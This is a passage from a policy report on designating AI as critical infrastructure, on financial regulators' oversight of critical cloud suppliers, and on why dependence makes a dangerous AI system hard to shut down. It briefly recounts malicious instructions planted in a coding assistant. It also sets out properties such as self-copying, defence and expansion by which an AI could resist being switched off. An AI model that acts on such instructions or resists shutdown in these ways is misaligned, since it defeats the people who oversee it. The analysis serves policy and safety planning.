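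Designation also does not bring general immunity from lawsuits. The old councils protected members from some legal risks when they discussed incidents together, but DHS left those protections out of ANCHOR-CI, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. According to PolicyRisk's summary, a separate law narrowly protects private organisations that share cyber threat data in good faith. That protection does not depend on designation, and it would not stop a hospital from suing a developer over a faulty model.

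### CISA's four tests

In 2021 CISA proposed four tests for deciding whether an industry should become a critical infrastructure sector. The tests are guidance, so the president can ignore them, but Americans for Responsible Innovation builds its case around them.

#### A coherent sector

A critical infrastructure sector has to be a collection of assets, systems or networks that provide common functions. Americans for Responsible Innovation would include in an AI sector organisations at every layer of the supply chain whose "primary purpose" is AI.

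This definition works for OpenAI and Anthropic. It works less well for Amazon, which is mainly a retailer and a general cloud company, even though many AI applications run in its data centres. It also seems to leave out a bank's in-house fraud model, whose loss the bank's customers would notice sooner than the loss of any chatbot. AI probably still passes this test, but mainly because the test is easy. Existing sectors are not much better defined, and "commercial facilities", for example, includes shopping centres, stadiums and casinos.

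#### Debilitating loss

A sector counts as critical infrastructure only if disrupting it would do debilitating harm to security, the economy, or public health or safety. Much of the group's evidence shows only that people use AI. For example, the group cites a 2025 survey in which 51 percent of professional developers said they used AI coding tools every day, and it lists government uses such as predicting flight delays and reviewing drug applications. But developers can still write code without these tools, and airports can run without delay predictions.

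A more troubling incident occurred in July 2025, when an attacker slipped malicious instructions into the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. Only a syntax error stopped the instructions from running. The incident shows how many users one compromised tool can reach, but the tool could have done damage while it was still working, not because it was lost. The 2001 definition covers "incapacity or destruction", which fits an outage better than a secretly altered model.

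Americans for Responsible Innovation also describes how AI could be cut off. Most AI data centres have only short-term backup power, and the large power transformers that serve them can take months or years to replace. These are serious weaknesses, but how much they matter depends on what the data centre is used for. The group notes that losing 0.1 percent of network data can stall the training of a model, but a stalled training run would not harm a patient or a bank customer that day.

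The evidence that general-purpose models meet this test is therefore weak, because few essential services need them from hour to hour. It is much stronger for the cloud computing they run on, as the Iranian strikes on AWS showed. Models could quickly come to meet the test if hospitals and banks remove the staff who can now take over when the models fail.

#### A gap in governance

The case for designation also requires that existing rules and institutions are failing to manage the sector's risks. The United States has no single AI regulator, but lead agencies have had to assess AI risks in each of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. GAO found gaps in the guidance DHS gave them, and DHS agreed to fix those gaps. The assessments cover how each sector uses AI, so the energy agency can study AI in power grids and the health agency can study it in hospitals without either examining the developer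 that supplies both.

President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, filled part of the gap. It set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order also rules out using the scheme to create a compulsory licence for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the aim as expanding voluntary oversight.

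AI meets this test more clearly than the others, because no US agency can require a leading developer to keep its service running or to help customers prepare a fallback. But designation alone would do little to fix this, because it adds few powers to compel companies.

#### A benefit from coordination

Finally, the sector must benefit from the coordination that designation brings. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that a company has good commercial reasons to protect its own systems, but that this protection "stops at the firm's perimeter". This is a sound argument for coordination, because governments have intelligence that companies lack and a flaw in one model can affect users in several industries.

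However, the US government has begun coordinating AI developers and essential services without a designation. In July 2026 it announced a group in which they can share what they learn about software flaws and avoid duplicating work, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The group deals with weaknesses that AI can find in other software, so its creation doesn't show that anyone is planning for the loss of an AI supplier.

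CISA may also be too weak to take on another sector. McKay (2026) reports in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* that the agency has lost roughly a third of its staff under Trump and cut back its help to infrastructure operators. By May it had not replaced the chief AI officer who left in 2025, and it had not been among the agencies with early access to Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's risk management centre, told CyberScoop that the existing 16 sectors are "all over the place in terms of how they're functioning". Coordination has benefits, but a new sector would probably deliver little of them without more staff and money.

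### Why space and the bioeconomy were left out

Space and the bioeconomy, which uses biological processes to make things, have also been considered for designation. DHS raised the possibility of adding both in a 2022 report to Congress, and the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a think tank, argued for adding space in 2023. Biden added neither in NSM-22.

Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that AI qualifies as critical infrastructure even though space and the bioeconomy did not. Nobody has authority over AI comparable to the oversight regulators already had over much of the space industry. AI also faces unusual risks, such as poisoned training data and stolen model weights, while officials thought the bioeconomy's risks were not unique enough.

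The comparison with space helps the group's case less than the group suggests. Officials said that a separate sector did not "make sense" because space was already part of "many different sectors". The same is true of AI, and the group itself stresses in its paper how deeply other industries have absorbed it. The lack of a regulator is a separate issue and does not remove this objection.

The comparison with the bioeconomy is more persuasive, because training-data poisoning has no close equivalent in most industries. Stolen weights are a weaker example, because the original model keeps working for every customer after a thief copies it. The theft hurts the developer and may help a foreign rival. Preventing it may be worthwhile for national security, but would not protect a hospital that relies on the model from an outage.

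### The case against a new sector

An AI sector that stretched from chip factories to power lines could be too broad to produce a useful list of critical assets, and opponents of designation can point to an earlier federal list that had vague criteria. Between 2003 and 2006, the US government's database of critical assets grew from 160 entries to 77,069, including petting zoos and water parks, according to the Congressional Research Service. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York listed subway stations separately. Officials later narrowed a priority list to 1,404 assets, but in 2022 CISA and others told auditors that the programme's results were of little use.

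A new sector could also duplicate existing ones. A data centre already relies on power companies in the energy sector and network operators in the communications sector, and its own computers fit easily into the information technology sector. Its owner might have to answer similar questions from several agencies. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told CyberScoop that choosing a lead agency for AI would set off a turf war, since the Commerce and Treasury departments have been prominent in AI policy. Under ANCHOR-CI, he said, CISA's director can add individual companies to existing sectors, so OpenAI could join the information technology sector without a new one being created.

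Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the proposal, replied that CISA is used to problems that cross industries, and that AI will be so widespread that its lead agency needs to work with every department. Hayden and Kolasky expect leading AI companies or models to be covered eventually, and disagree with her mostly about how that should happen. Both now work for contractors that could gain from more security spending, so their forecasts call for some caution.

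The concern about industry influence is harder to dismiss. CISA's director approves and removes council members, and Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, Palantir's chief information security officer, as director. If the Senate confirmed him and CISA took charge of an AI sector, a recent employee of a large AI vendor would help decide which companies the government listened to in private. The proposal also includes oversight of industry, though, as Americans for Responsible Innovation wants officials to audit data centres' security and develop enforceable standards.

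### Would designation widen surveillance of critics?

Boguslaw reported a more alarming objection in the American Prospect in November 2026. Unnamed sources told the magazine that designation would "serve largely to step up surveillance activities on individual critics" of AI. This is a prediction about a measure nobody has adopted, and it is hard to judge because the sources are anonymous. There is better evidence about existing monitoring.

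An Anthropic job advertisement quoted in an earlier article by Boguslaw lists "activism", along with terrorism and crime, among the threats the new employee would track. Some of the company's concerns are plainly about safety. It reported a man to the police after he told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had Dario Amodei "in his sights", though he later said he was joking. Boguslaw (2026) reports that private intelligence firms also sell threat reports about opponents of data centres, and that one offered a product to the federal energy regulator. Attack of the Fanboy's *Over 1,000 leaked government pages*, a second-hand account, says that leaked documents obtained by WIRED show the FBI and DHS paying attention to critics of AI.

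All of this happened without a designation. Supporters can say that designation is therefore not the cause, while opponents can say that it would make an existing practice worse. The law gives opponents some support:

- DHS described ANCHOR-CI as a set of forums in which law enforcement and intelligence officials can discuss threats with private operators, in wording quoted by Smart Cities Dive. A designated AI sector would have a regular seat there.
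- In the Homeland Security Act of 2002, Congress defined terrorism to include crimes "potentially destructive of critical infrastructure" when they appear intended to coerce the public or the government. A protester who sabotaged a data centre might fall under that definition today, but designation would make the argument easier.
- More than a dozen states have raised the penalties for trespass or damage at critical infrastructure since 2017. These laws generally list the facilities they cover, so a federal designation would not add data centres automatically, though it would give state legislators a reason to add them.

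None of these provisions makes it a crime to criticise AI, and a council meeting gives the police no new power to search or wiretap anyone. The prediction that companies would use the meetings to influence whom the government regards as a threat goes beyond what the law provides, but it is plausible because companies would be describing dangers to their own property in meetings closed to the public.

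The proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation deals mainly with threats from foreign governments, hackers and saboteurs. Under it, intelligence agencies would be asked to share their assessments of risks to the sector "as permitted by law", but not to watch critics. *Cops Are Spying on People Who Criticize AI Data Centers Online* reports a similar assurance from a Philadelphia police spokesperson, who said the local intelligence centre "recognizes and respects" peaceful advocacy. Outsiders cannot easily check such assurances. A president who wanted to designate AI could reduce the risk of surveillance by banning the councils from collecting or exchanging information about lawful protest, and by having an inspector general publish an annual check.

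### Where CISA and the White House stand

CISA does not treat AI itself as critical infrastructure. According to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, acting director Nick Andersen said that AI is "generated and derived from" things that critical infrastructure provides. But he also said that "the things that go into AI and make it work are probably critical", with data centres and communications given as examples.

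Andersen has also been moving CISA away from broad sectors. In March 2026 he said that the government should not stick rigidly to designated lead agencies (CyberScoop). By November CISA had picked about 100 vital companies for talks about their security (Starks, 2026, *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*). The agency's strategic plan mentions AI only briefly, but it promises guidance on reliance on outside suppliers (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*). That guidance could help AI users more than a new AI sector would, if it covers the models behind the products they buy.

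The White House prefers voluntary cooperation and had not designated AI as critical infrastructure by early December 2026. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has presented AI mainly as a tool for defending infrastructure, while urging chief executives to monitor AI agents (Starks, 2026, *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*). The White House has also set up an AI task force, but public discussion of it has left out CISA, the agency that would probably lead an AI sector (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). A designation therefore looks unlikely soon, although a major attack or outage could change that within days.

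### Britain's narrower choice

On 12 September 2024 the UK government made data centres, which house AI systems, part of its critical national infrastructure, the first addition since space and defence in 2015. The United States later refused to give space the same status, which suggests that designation depends as much on how a government organises its work as on how important an industry is.

Ministers promised data-centre operators a dedicated team of officials to watch for threats, priority access to the security agencies and coordination with the emergency services in a crisis. They did not promise to cover operators' losses, and they did not give AI developers or models the same status.

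Designation put no new legal duties on operators. Ministers needed a separate law for that, and introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025, 14 months after designation. As introduced, the bill would require larger data centres to manage security risks and report serious incidents, with the communications regulator Ofcom helping to oversee them. It would generally apply from one megawatt of capacity, or ten megawatts for a data centre that a company runs only for itself. Planning policy changes that favoured data centres were also separate from designation, and came in December 2024.

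It is hard to tell how much the designation has achieved, because much of the help is confidential and there seems to be no public account of a crisis in which it made a difference. It also does not protect AI users from failures in data centres abroad. If a British hospital's note-taking tool calls a model that runs in Virginia, protecting data centres in Hertfordshire will not keep the tool working.

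### A function, a building, a company or a model?

Whether AI should be designated critical infrastructure depends on how officials carry out the designation. The Congressional Research Service distinguishes protecting particular assets from protecting the functions they serve. To protect assets, officials identify the data centre whose failure would do the most harm, then add guards and improve its security. Protecting functions involves working out how hospitals would keep treating patients without that data centre, and adding spare capacity, plans and training so that no single part is so critical. US policy mixes the two approaches, but Biden's directive put more weight on identifying particular assets, and CISA's talks with 100 companies continue in that direction.

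Applied to AI, the asset approach would mostly protect buildings and the companies that own them from attack. It would also protect models from theft and tampering. It would not by itself protect a company from bankruptcy or stop a regulator from ordering a dangerous model offline. But it could indirectly make both outcomes less likely, because a company could cite its place on an official list of systemically important entities when arguing for a loan or lenient regulation. The largest US banks benefited from a similar assurance in 1984.

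The function approach would do more for patients and bank customers, and would give suppliers a weaker claim to special treatment, because it aims to make each supplier easier to do without. The case for treating large data centres and cloud services as critical infrastructure is already good, and CISA could do that within existing sectors. The case for a separate AI sector is weaker for now, because there is little evidence that losing the models themselves would be debilitating. If a president creates one, the lead agency should first find out which essential services rely on which models, and then make sure those services have a working fallback.

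## What duties do financial regulators place on critical suppliers?

Some technology suppliers already have legal duties because of their importance to finance. The European Union and the United Kingdom both let financial regulators directly oversee a "critical third party", an outside supplier that many financial firms rely on. EU authorities named 19 such suppliers in November 2025, and the UK had named nine by the end of November 2026. None of these suppliers mainly develops AI models.

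### Why rules for each bank miss a shared danger

Regulators have long made each bank responsible for its own suppliers. A UK bank must list its important business services, such as payments, and set an "impact tolerance" for each, meaning the most disruption it can allow. It must also identify what each service depends on, including any AI model, and show that it could stay within the tolerance in a severe but plausible scenario.

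Suppose forty banks use the same AI supplier for fraud checks, and each has a good plan to switch to the second-largest supplier within a day. A supervisor who reads any one plan will probably approve it, though the second supplier may not have the capacity to serve all forty banks at once. No bank could find this problem alone, because it cannot see its rivals' contracts. A bank that suspected it could pay to reserve capacity, but that would only move the shortage to another bank.

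Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, describes this as a dependency that firms "cannot see from their own vantage point" and cannot reduce through their own controls. Shelby adds that an impact tolerance based on time does not detect when a tool keeps running but gets worse. If a bank starts lending to a new kind of customer, its credit model may score every application on time but get more and more of them wrong, and the bank will record no breach.

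The EU's AI Act mostly deals with whether an AI system is safe, fair and well documented. A bank could meet all the Act's requirements and still be unable to operate if its AI supplier disappeared.

### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Under it, financial firms keep registers of their technology contracts, and the EU's banking, insurance and markets authorities use the registers to find suppliers that many firms share. To decide whether a supplier is critical, they consider:

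- how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services;
- how important the firms that rely on it are to the financial system;
- whether those firms need it for critical functions, directly or through a subcontractor;
- how hard it would be to replace.

Reliance through subcontractors matters especially for AI, since a bank's software vendor may be calling a model that the bank knows nothing about.

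One of the three authorities then leads the oversight of each critical supplier. It can demand documents, question staff and inspect premises, including data centres. It can also recommend changes to the supplier's security, contract terms or use of subcontractors. The suppliers pay for the oversight through fees that rise with their turnover.

A supplier that withholds information or obstructs an inspection faces a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. AWS's revenue was $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If the authorities could count all of that revenue, the maximum penalty would be about $4.6 million a day, or roughly $850 million over six months, which is only half a percent of a year's revenue.

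The authorities cannot impose this penalty on a supplier just for rejecting a recommendation. The supplier has 60 days to accept the recommendation or explain why it won't, and the authorities can publicise an inadequate answer. As a last resort, national regulators can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. This threat is least believable when the banks have no substitute, because carrying it out would cause the disruption that DORA is meant to prevent, although the law gives such a supplier no exemption.

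#### The November 2025 list

The authorities published their first list on 18 November 2025. It included AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* also names IBM, the telecoms company Orange and Tata Consultancy Services. Other suppliers on the list run data centres or sell market data.

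The list of designated critical suppliers includes Google, which develops its own AI models, and Amazon and Microsoft, which sell access to other companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, and the authorities have not designated any company specifically as a supplier of AI models.

The list may also miss suppliers whose failures do a lot of damage. A-Team Insight, a financial technology publication, stressed that disruptive incidents had come from suppliers outside the list. Neither Cloudflare nor CrowdStrike is on it, though a Cloudflare fault made ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many people on the day the authorities published the list. A list based on financial firms' technology contracts should include the big cloud companies, but is less likely to include a company that carries traffic for a supplier's supplier.

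### Britain's critical third parties

The UK's regime came into force on 1 January 2025, but it applied to no suppliers for its first 18 months. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee said the Treasury must designate the major AI and cloud providers. The Treasury replied in April that it expected to make its first decisions by the end of the year.

On 10 July, HM Treasury designated the local arms of Microsoft, Google Cloud, AWS and Oracle as critical third parties, with effect from 13 July (*UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. It included BlackRock because of Aladdin, the investment management software BlackRock provides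 to other institutions. Form3 processes payments.

The Treasury may designate a supplier as critical only if failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) then oversees the supplier jointly with the Bank of England and the Bank's supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority. Their oversight covers only the services that matter to the whole financial system, so it excludes most of Amazon's business.

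Critical suppliers must follow six fundamental rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’*. These resemble the broad principles that banks follow, such as acting with integrity and being open with regulators. More detailed rules require suppliers to test how they would handle severe disruption, report major incidents and assess their own compliance. They must also plan for the end of a service, including how customers would get their data back. The first four suppliers' initial self-assessments were due around 13 October, according to Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #5* (2026).

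The UK regulators cannot fine a critical supplier, but they can give it directions, criticise it publicly and, as a last resort, restrict or ban its services to financial firms. As with the EU's last resort, a ban on AWS is hard to imagine, although banks could probably survive without one payments company if they had time to switch.

#### Should AI developers be on the UK list?

None of the nine is a stand-alone AI model developer. The Treasury chose the first four because they are the largest cloud suppliers to UK finance, according to a letter quoted in HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026). Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, welcomed the decision and said "there may come a time" to consider particular AI firms.

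Leaving them out is defensible for now, because few essential financial services seem to need a general-purpose model from hour to hour. That could change fairly quickly. The Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned, predicts that much of financial services' critical infrastructure will run on AI by 2030.

The current regime covers only some AI failures. Suppose a bank uses Claude through AWS. Regulators can examine how AWS would recover from a data centre failure. But they would have no direct power over Anthropic under this regime if it released an update that made Claude worse at spotting fraud. They could ask AWS how it manages its own suppliers, but AWS cannot retrain Claude.

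The regulators should soon be better able to judge when AI developers belong on the list. From 18 March 2027, new rules will require financial firms to report operational incidents and their use of third parties. HSF Kramer expects these reports to help identify future candidates. The EU required its registers before it chose its critical suppliers, which seems the better order.

### New York's guidance and the October inquiries

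The United States has no equivalent public list of critical technology suppliers to banks, though a 1962 law lets federal regulators examine companies that perform certain services for banks. New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises many banks and insurers, still oversees suppliers mainly through those firms. American Banker's *New York says banks are responsible for vendors' cyber risk* reports that the department holds that firms cannot pass responsibility for compliance to a vendor.

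On 10 September 2026 the department published guidance on cyber risk assessments. According to *New York tells banks to find their single points of failure* (Pape, 2026), the department now asks firms to find where several critical functions rely on one provider, a request missing from its earlier guidance on vendors. A bank might have separate contracts for fraud checks, customer service and document processing, each with a different manager and a tolerable risk of failure. If all three tools run on one company's systems, the bank could lose them together.

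The letter creates no new rules, but examiners will use it as their standard, according to WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Risk Assessments* (2026). Firms already have to update their assessments at least once a year and after any change that materially affects their cyber risk. According to the letter, significant developments in technology, such as frontier AI models, may be a reason for an update.

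The guidance improves on checking vendors one at a time, but it covers only each bank's own functions. A bank could follow it fully and still not know that thirty other banks depend on the same provider. Some banks will struggle even to check their own suppliers. *New York puts bank boards on the hook for vendor tech* (Pape, 2026) reports a survey in which only 58 percent of community and midsize banks had the right to audit their IT provider. Small banks have little power to demand better terms from a large supplier. This is another argument for direct oversight, because a regulator can make one request on behalf of every customer.

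By October, supervisors in several countries were questioning banks about AI, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026), which relied on six unnamed people familiar with the matter. Three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

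Most of these questions concern attacks and runaway agents rather than the loss of a supplier. A good recovery plan helps in either case, so the European approach does more to address dependence. The American question about Chinese technology could even make dependence worse, because some of the models a bank can run on its own computers come from Chinese developers. A supervisor who discouraged them for security reasons would also remove a possible fallback.

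Finding a dependency also helps only if supervisors can make the bank fix it. US regulators have recently made it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to drop those policies because they could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

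### Does critical status imply a guarantee?

Being on one of these lists officially confirms that a supplier's failure could do serious damage. Lenders might conclude that the government would not let the supplier fail, and so charge it less interest. That would create the same moral hazard as with large banks. The wording of the UK test makes this worry reasonable, because a critical supplier that ran out of money could ask for a loan and point out that the Treasury had found that its failure could threaten financial stability.

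UK authorities have tried to limit what the status means. In its letter, the Treasury says that designation "does not imply any judgement on the quality, security or reliability" of a supplier's services. FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) adds that designation is not the same as authorisation and that the Treasury can remove it. The rules forbid suppliers from advertising the status as an endorsement.

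These are good replies to the worry that banks will treat the list as a seal of approval, but not to the worry about rescue, because a government can say that it has no opinion on a supplier's quality and still be unable to let it fail. The requirement to plan for the end of a service is a better answer, because a supplier has a weaker claim to a rescue if its customers can, in practice, get their data back and move. But neither DORA nor the UK regime includes a procedure for keeping a bankrupt supplier's service running, so a government would have to improvise if a critical supplier were failing.

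There is little direct evidence on whether lenders treat designation as a guarantee. Amazon, Microsoft and Google could borrow cheaply before they were designated, so a small drop in their borrowing costs would be almost impossible to detect. Form3 is far smaller and would make a better test, but it has been designated for less than a month.

Older cases suggest that investors can either value or dislike such a status. An official assurance lifted the largest US banks' shares in 1984, but it was a promise of rescue, which the EU and UK authorities have not made. After the 2008 crisis, US officials designated several large non-bank financial companies as systemically important, which brought stricter supervision. General Electric's finance arm shed the label after selling much of its business. The insurer MetLife went to court to escape it, and its shares rose by about 5 percent on the day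 it won in 2016. Its investors apparently thought that the duties would cost more than any implied guarantee was worth.

Critical technology suppliers face much lighter duties than MetLife did, since they do not have to hold extra capital. This makes the status less of a burden, so even a small implied guarantee could make it attractive. The largest AI and cloud providers expected to become critical third parties and supported the regime, according to Financial Institutions News. They may see an advantage in the status, or they may just have been polite about a rule they could not avoid. DORA lets unlisted suppliers ask to join the EU's list, and if many did, that would be much better evidence that they value the status.

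### Do the costs favour the largest suppliers?

Regulation often helps big companies because much of the cost of complying is fixed. A compliance team that costs £5 million a year takes 0.1 percent of revenue from a supplier with sales of £5 billion, but 10 percent from one with sales of £50 million. If both had to meet the same rules, the smaller one might give up selling to banks.

Direct oversight mostly avoids this problem because it applies only to critical suppliers, most of which are large. The rules on individual banks are more likely to cause it. Banks have to vet every supplier of an important service, write contracts that allow for audits and plan how they would leave. A large cloud company can prepare one set of documents for hundreds of banks, while a new AI company may have to answer each bank's questions from scratch. A bank's purchasing department may then prefer the supplier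 it has already vetted, which would increase concentration even though each bank is being careful.

Nobody seems to have measured how large these effects are. The UK government published no impact assessment with its July designations, and Information Matters notes that the government consulted only the three regulators and the four companies concerned. Smaller rivals, who could have said whether they would lose customers under the rules, were not consulted.

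AI developers can also reduce their own costs by selling to banks through a cloud company that has already passed the banks' checks. The developer gets customers sooner, and the bank avoids vetting another vendor. But the more models banks buy this way, the more they depend on the same few cloud companies.

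## Does dependence make a dangerous AI system harder to switch off?

Financial regulators would find it hardest to ban a critical supplier that banks cannot replace, and the same difficulty arises with any AI system that people rely on and later find to be dangerous. An outage or a bankruptcy stops a service whether or not anyone wants it to, but somebody has to choose to shut down a dangerous system while it still works and most of its users are happy with it.

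### What makes a system hard to unplug

Some writers on AI safety use the ungainly word "un-unpluggability" for the difficulty of shutting a system down. Six properties contribute to it, and enough of any one could be sufficient:

- Speed: the system gains power faster than people can react.
- Imperceptibility: people do not notice how powerful or harmful the system has become until it is too late.
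- Robustness: the system has backups, so it survives the loss of a data centre.
- Dependence: a shutdown would damage other things that people value.
- Defence: the system has protection, such as weapons, hacking skills, propaganda or favourable laws.
- Expansion: the system copies itself or keeps growing.

Robustness and dependence are already common in commercial AI, because customers want reliable services and suppliers want to keep their customers. Developers have much less reason to build a system that copies itself or resists its owner, so those properties would more likely arise through mistakes, malice or the system's own behaviour.

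Dependence makes a shutdown more harmful. A hospital can easily switch off an AI tool in the first month of use, but once it has cut staff and those who remain are out of practice, it has to choose between the risk of keeping a dangerous tool running and the harm to patients from switching it off.

Dependence also creates opposition to a shutdown, because anyone who would lose a job, a treatment or a convenience has a reason to lobby against it, challenge it in court or ignore it. Agreement is harder to reach when the loss is certain and the danger is disputed, and the patients who would lose treatment this week may not be the people at risk next year. People who ask whether "we" could unplug a dangerous AI system tend to assume that everyone would agree on the danger. The Pentagon kept using Claude in a war even after calling its maker a supply-chain risk.

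Some people who oppose a shutdown may be attached to the system rather than reliant on it for work. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT in August 2025, some users said they had lost a friend, and the company restored the model for paying customers within days. The protest delayed the model's removal from ChatGPT by about six months, to February 2026, even though a newer model was available and no hospital or bank was at stake.

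### When is a shutdown worth its cost?

A simple calculation shows how dependence changes the decision. All the figures in it are illustrative. Suppose a government learns that a widely used AI model might cause a disaster that would do $10 trillion of harm. Shutting the model down would certainly prevent the disaster, but would cost $200 billion in postponed treatment, blocked payments and lost output. If p is the probability of the disaster, the shutdown is worthwhile when

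p × $10 trillion > $200 billion,

which means when p is above 2 percent. If the model's users had a tested fallback that cut the cost of the shutdown to $40 billion, the threshold would fall to 0.4 percent.

Suppose the government's best estimate is 1 percent, so that the expected harm is $100 billion. The government should then switch the model off if the fallback exists and leave it running otherwise, even though the model is equally dangerous in both cases. A government that keeps a dangerous system running may therefore be acting reasonably, given how much people depend on the system, and the mistake may have been to let the dependence grow.

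The threshold for switching off a dangerous AI system is higher if the shutdown might not work, or if the government that bears the losses from the shutdown would suffer only part of the harm from leaving the system on.

| | Shutdown costs $200 billion | Shutdown costs $40 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown certainly prevents the disaster | 2% | 0.4% |
| Shutdown has a 50% chance of preventing it | 4% | 0.8% |
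| Shutdown certainly prevents it, but only a quarter of the harm would fall on the country that pays | 8% | 1.6% |

The calculation assigns a dollar value to deaths and gives each dollar of harm the same weight, whether or not the harm is reversible. A government that gave irreversible harm more weight would shut the model down at a lower probability of harm.

#### What uncertainty adds

Nobody would know the probability this precisely. Suppose one group of experts puts it at 0.1 percent and an equally credible group puts it at 10 percent. The average is about 5 percent, well above the 2 percent threshold, but anyone who wants the model to keep running can quote the lower figure.

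Waiting for better evidence is sometimes the right choice. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the danger is real, and a month's investigation would establish for certain whether it is. There is a 0.5 percent chance that the disaster happens during that month, an expected loss of $50 billion. There is also a 4.5 percent chance that the investigators confirm the danger in time and the government then pays $200 billion for the shutdown, which adds $9 billion. The expected cost of waiting is $59 billion, compared with $200 billion for an immediate shutdown, so the government should wait. With the fallback, waiting costs about $52 billion and an immediate shutdown costs $40 billion, so the government should shut the system down immediately.

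A correct decision to shut down a system will also usually look like a mistake. If officials shut systems down whenever the probability of disaster is just above 2 percent, about 49 of every 50 shutdowns will interrupt a system that would have caused no disaster. The public will see the cancelled operations and blocked payments each time, but won't see the disasters that were prevented. Officials who want to keep their jobs may therefore wait until the probability is far higher than 2 percent.

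#### What divided authority adds

Often no single person can order a shutdown. The developer controls the model, a cloud company runs it, a regulator supervises the bank that uses it, and the bank's managers control the application. Suppose five organisations all have to agree, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of agreeing when the danger is real. The chance that all five agree is about 33 percent (0.8⁵). If any one of them could stop the system alone, the chance of a shutdown would be above 99.9 percent.

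Giving five organisations a switch each makes it more likely that one of them will shut the system down by mistake. If each has a 2 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10 percent. Users who depend heavily on the system will object to that risk, so they have a reason to want more people to approve any shutdown, which makes a real emergency harder to handle.

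### Stopping a model, a supplier or all advanced AI

Arguments about whether people could "switch off AI" often run together actions that differ enormously in cost.

| Action | What users would have to do | What danger could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an older version of a model | Little, if their prompts and tests still work with it | Any flaw that the older version shares |
| Stop one model | Move to another model from the same supplier or a rival | Similar flaws in other models, and copies if the developer published the weights |
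| Stop one supplier | Move to a rival, which may lack the capacity | Dangers that the rivals' models share |
| Stop all advanced AI | Go back to simpler software and manual work | Operators who ignore the ban |

Developers already go back to older versions. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily. Going back is the easiest action and suits a fault that arrived with the latest update. It works only if the supplier has kept the older version and has chips free to run it. Customers who have rebuilt their products around the new version's abilities may also find that the old one cannot support them.

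Cutting off a data centre's electricity is a crude way to stop a dangerous AI model because it stops every program in the building, which might include hospital record and payment systems. Officials who do not know what else runs there cannot tell whom they would harm. If the model has copies elsewhere, those would keep running.

#### Why more suppliers could entrench AI

Having several suppliers makes any one easier to stop, but it may make AI as a whole harder to stop. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one supplier serves everybody and stopping it would cost $200 billion. Against a $10 trillion danger, the threshold is 2 percent. If four rivals then enter the market, with enough spare capacity to cover for any one company that fails, stopping one supplier would cost only $10 billion and the threshold would fall to 0.1 percent.

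But AI services are now so reliable that hospitals and banks give them more work and employ fewer people who could do it without AI. If stopping all five suppliers would cost $500 billion, the threshold for stopping them is 5 percent, more than twice what it was with a single supplier. The backups that remove a single point of failure also make the system harder to switch off.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how many models are dangerous. Having five suppliers is much safer than having one if a single company has released a faulty model, but moving customers between leading models does not help if they all have the same dangerous flaw. Rival models do share many mistakes, so a flaw common to all of them is plausible. A fallback that does not use advanced AI, such as trained staff or simple software, makes it less disruptive to shut down one model or all of them.

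### Two important systems that people did switch off

#### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both cases, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash, the EU followed a day later, and the United States a day after that, on 13 March. Airlines had to park 387 aircraft.

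The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States and longer elsewhere. It cost Boeing about $20 billion in fines, compensation and legal fees, and the company stopped building the MAX for several months. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. But the MAX made up less than 2 percent of the world's airliners, and many airlines still had older 737s. Southwest, its largest operator, had 34 in a fleet of about 750. The pandemic also reduced demand for flights from March 2020, so the last eight months of the grounding cost less than they otherwise would have.

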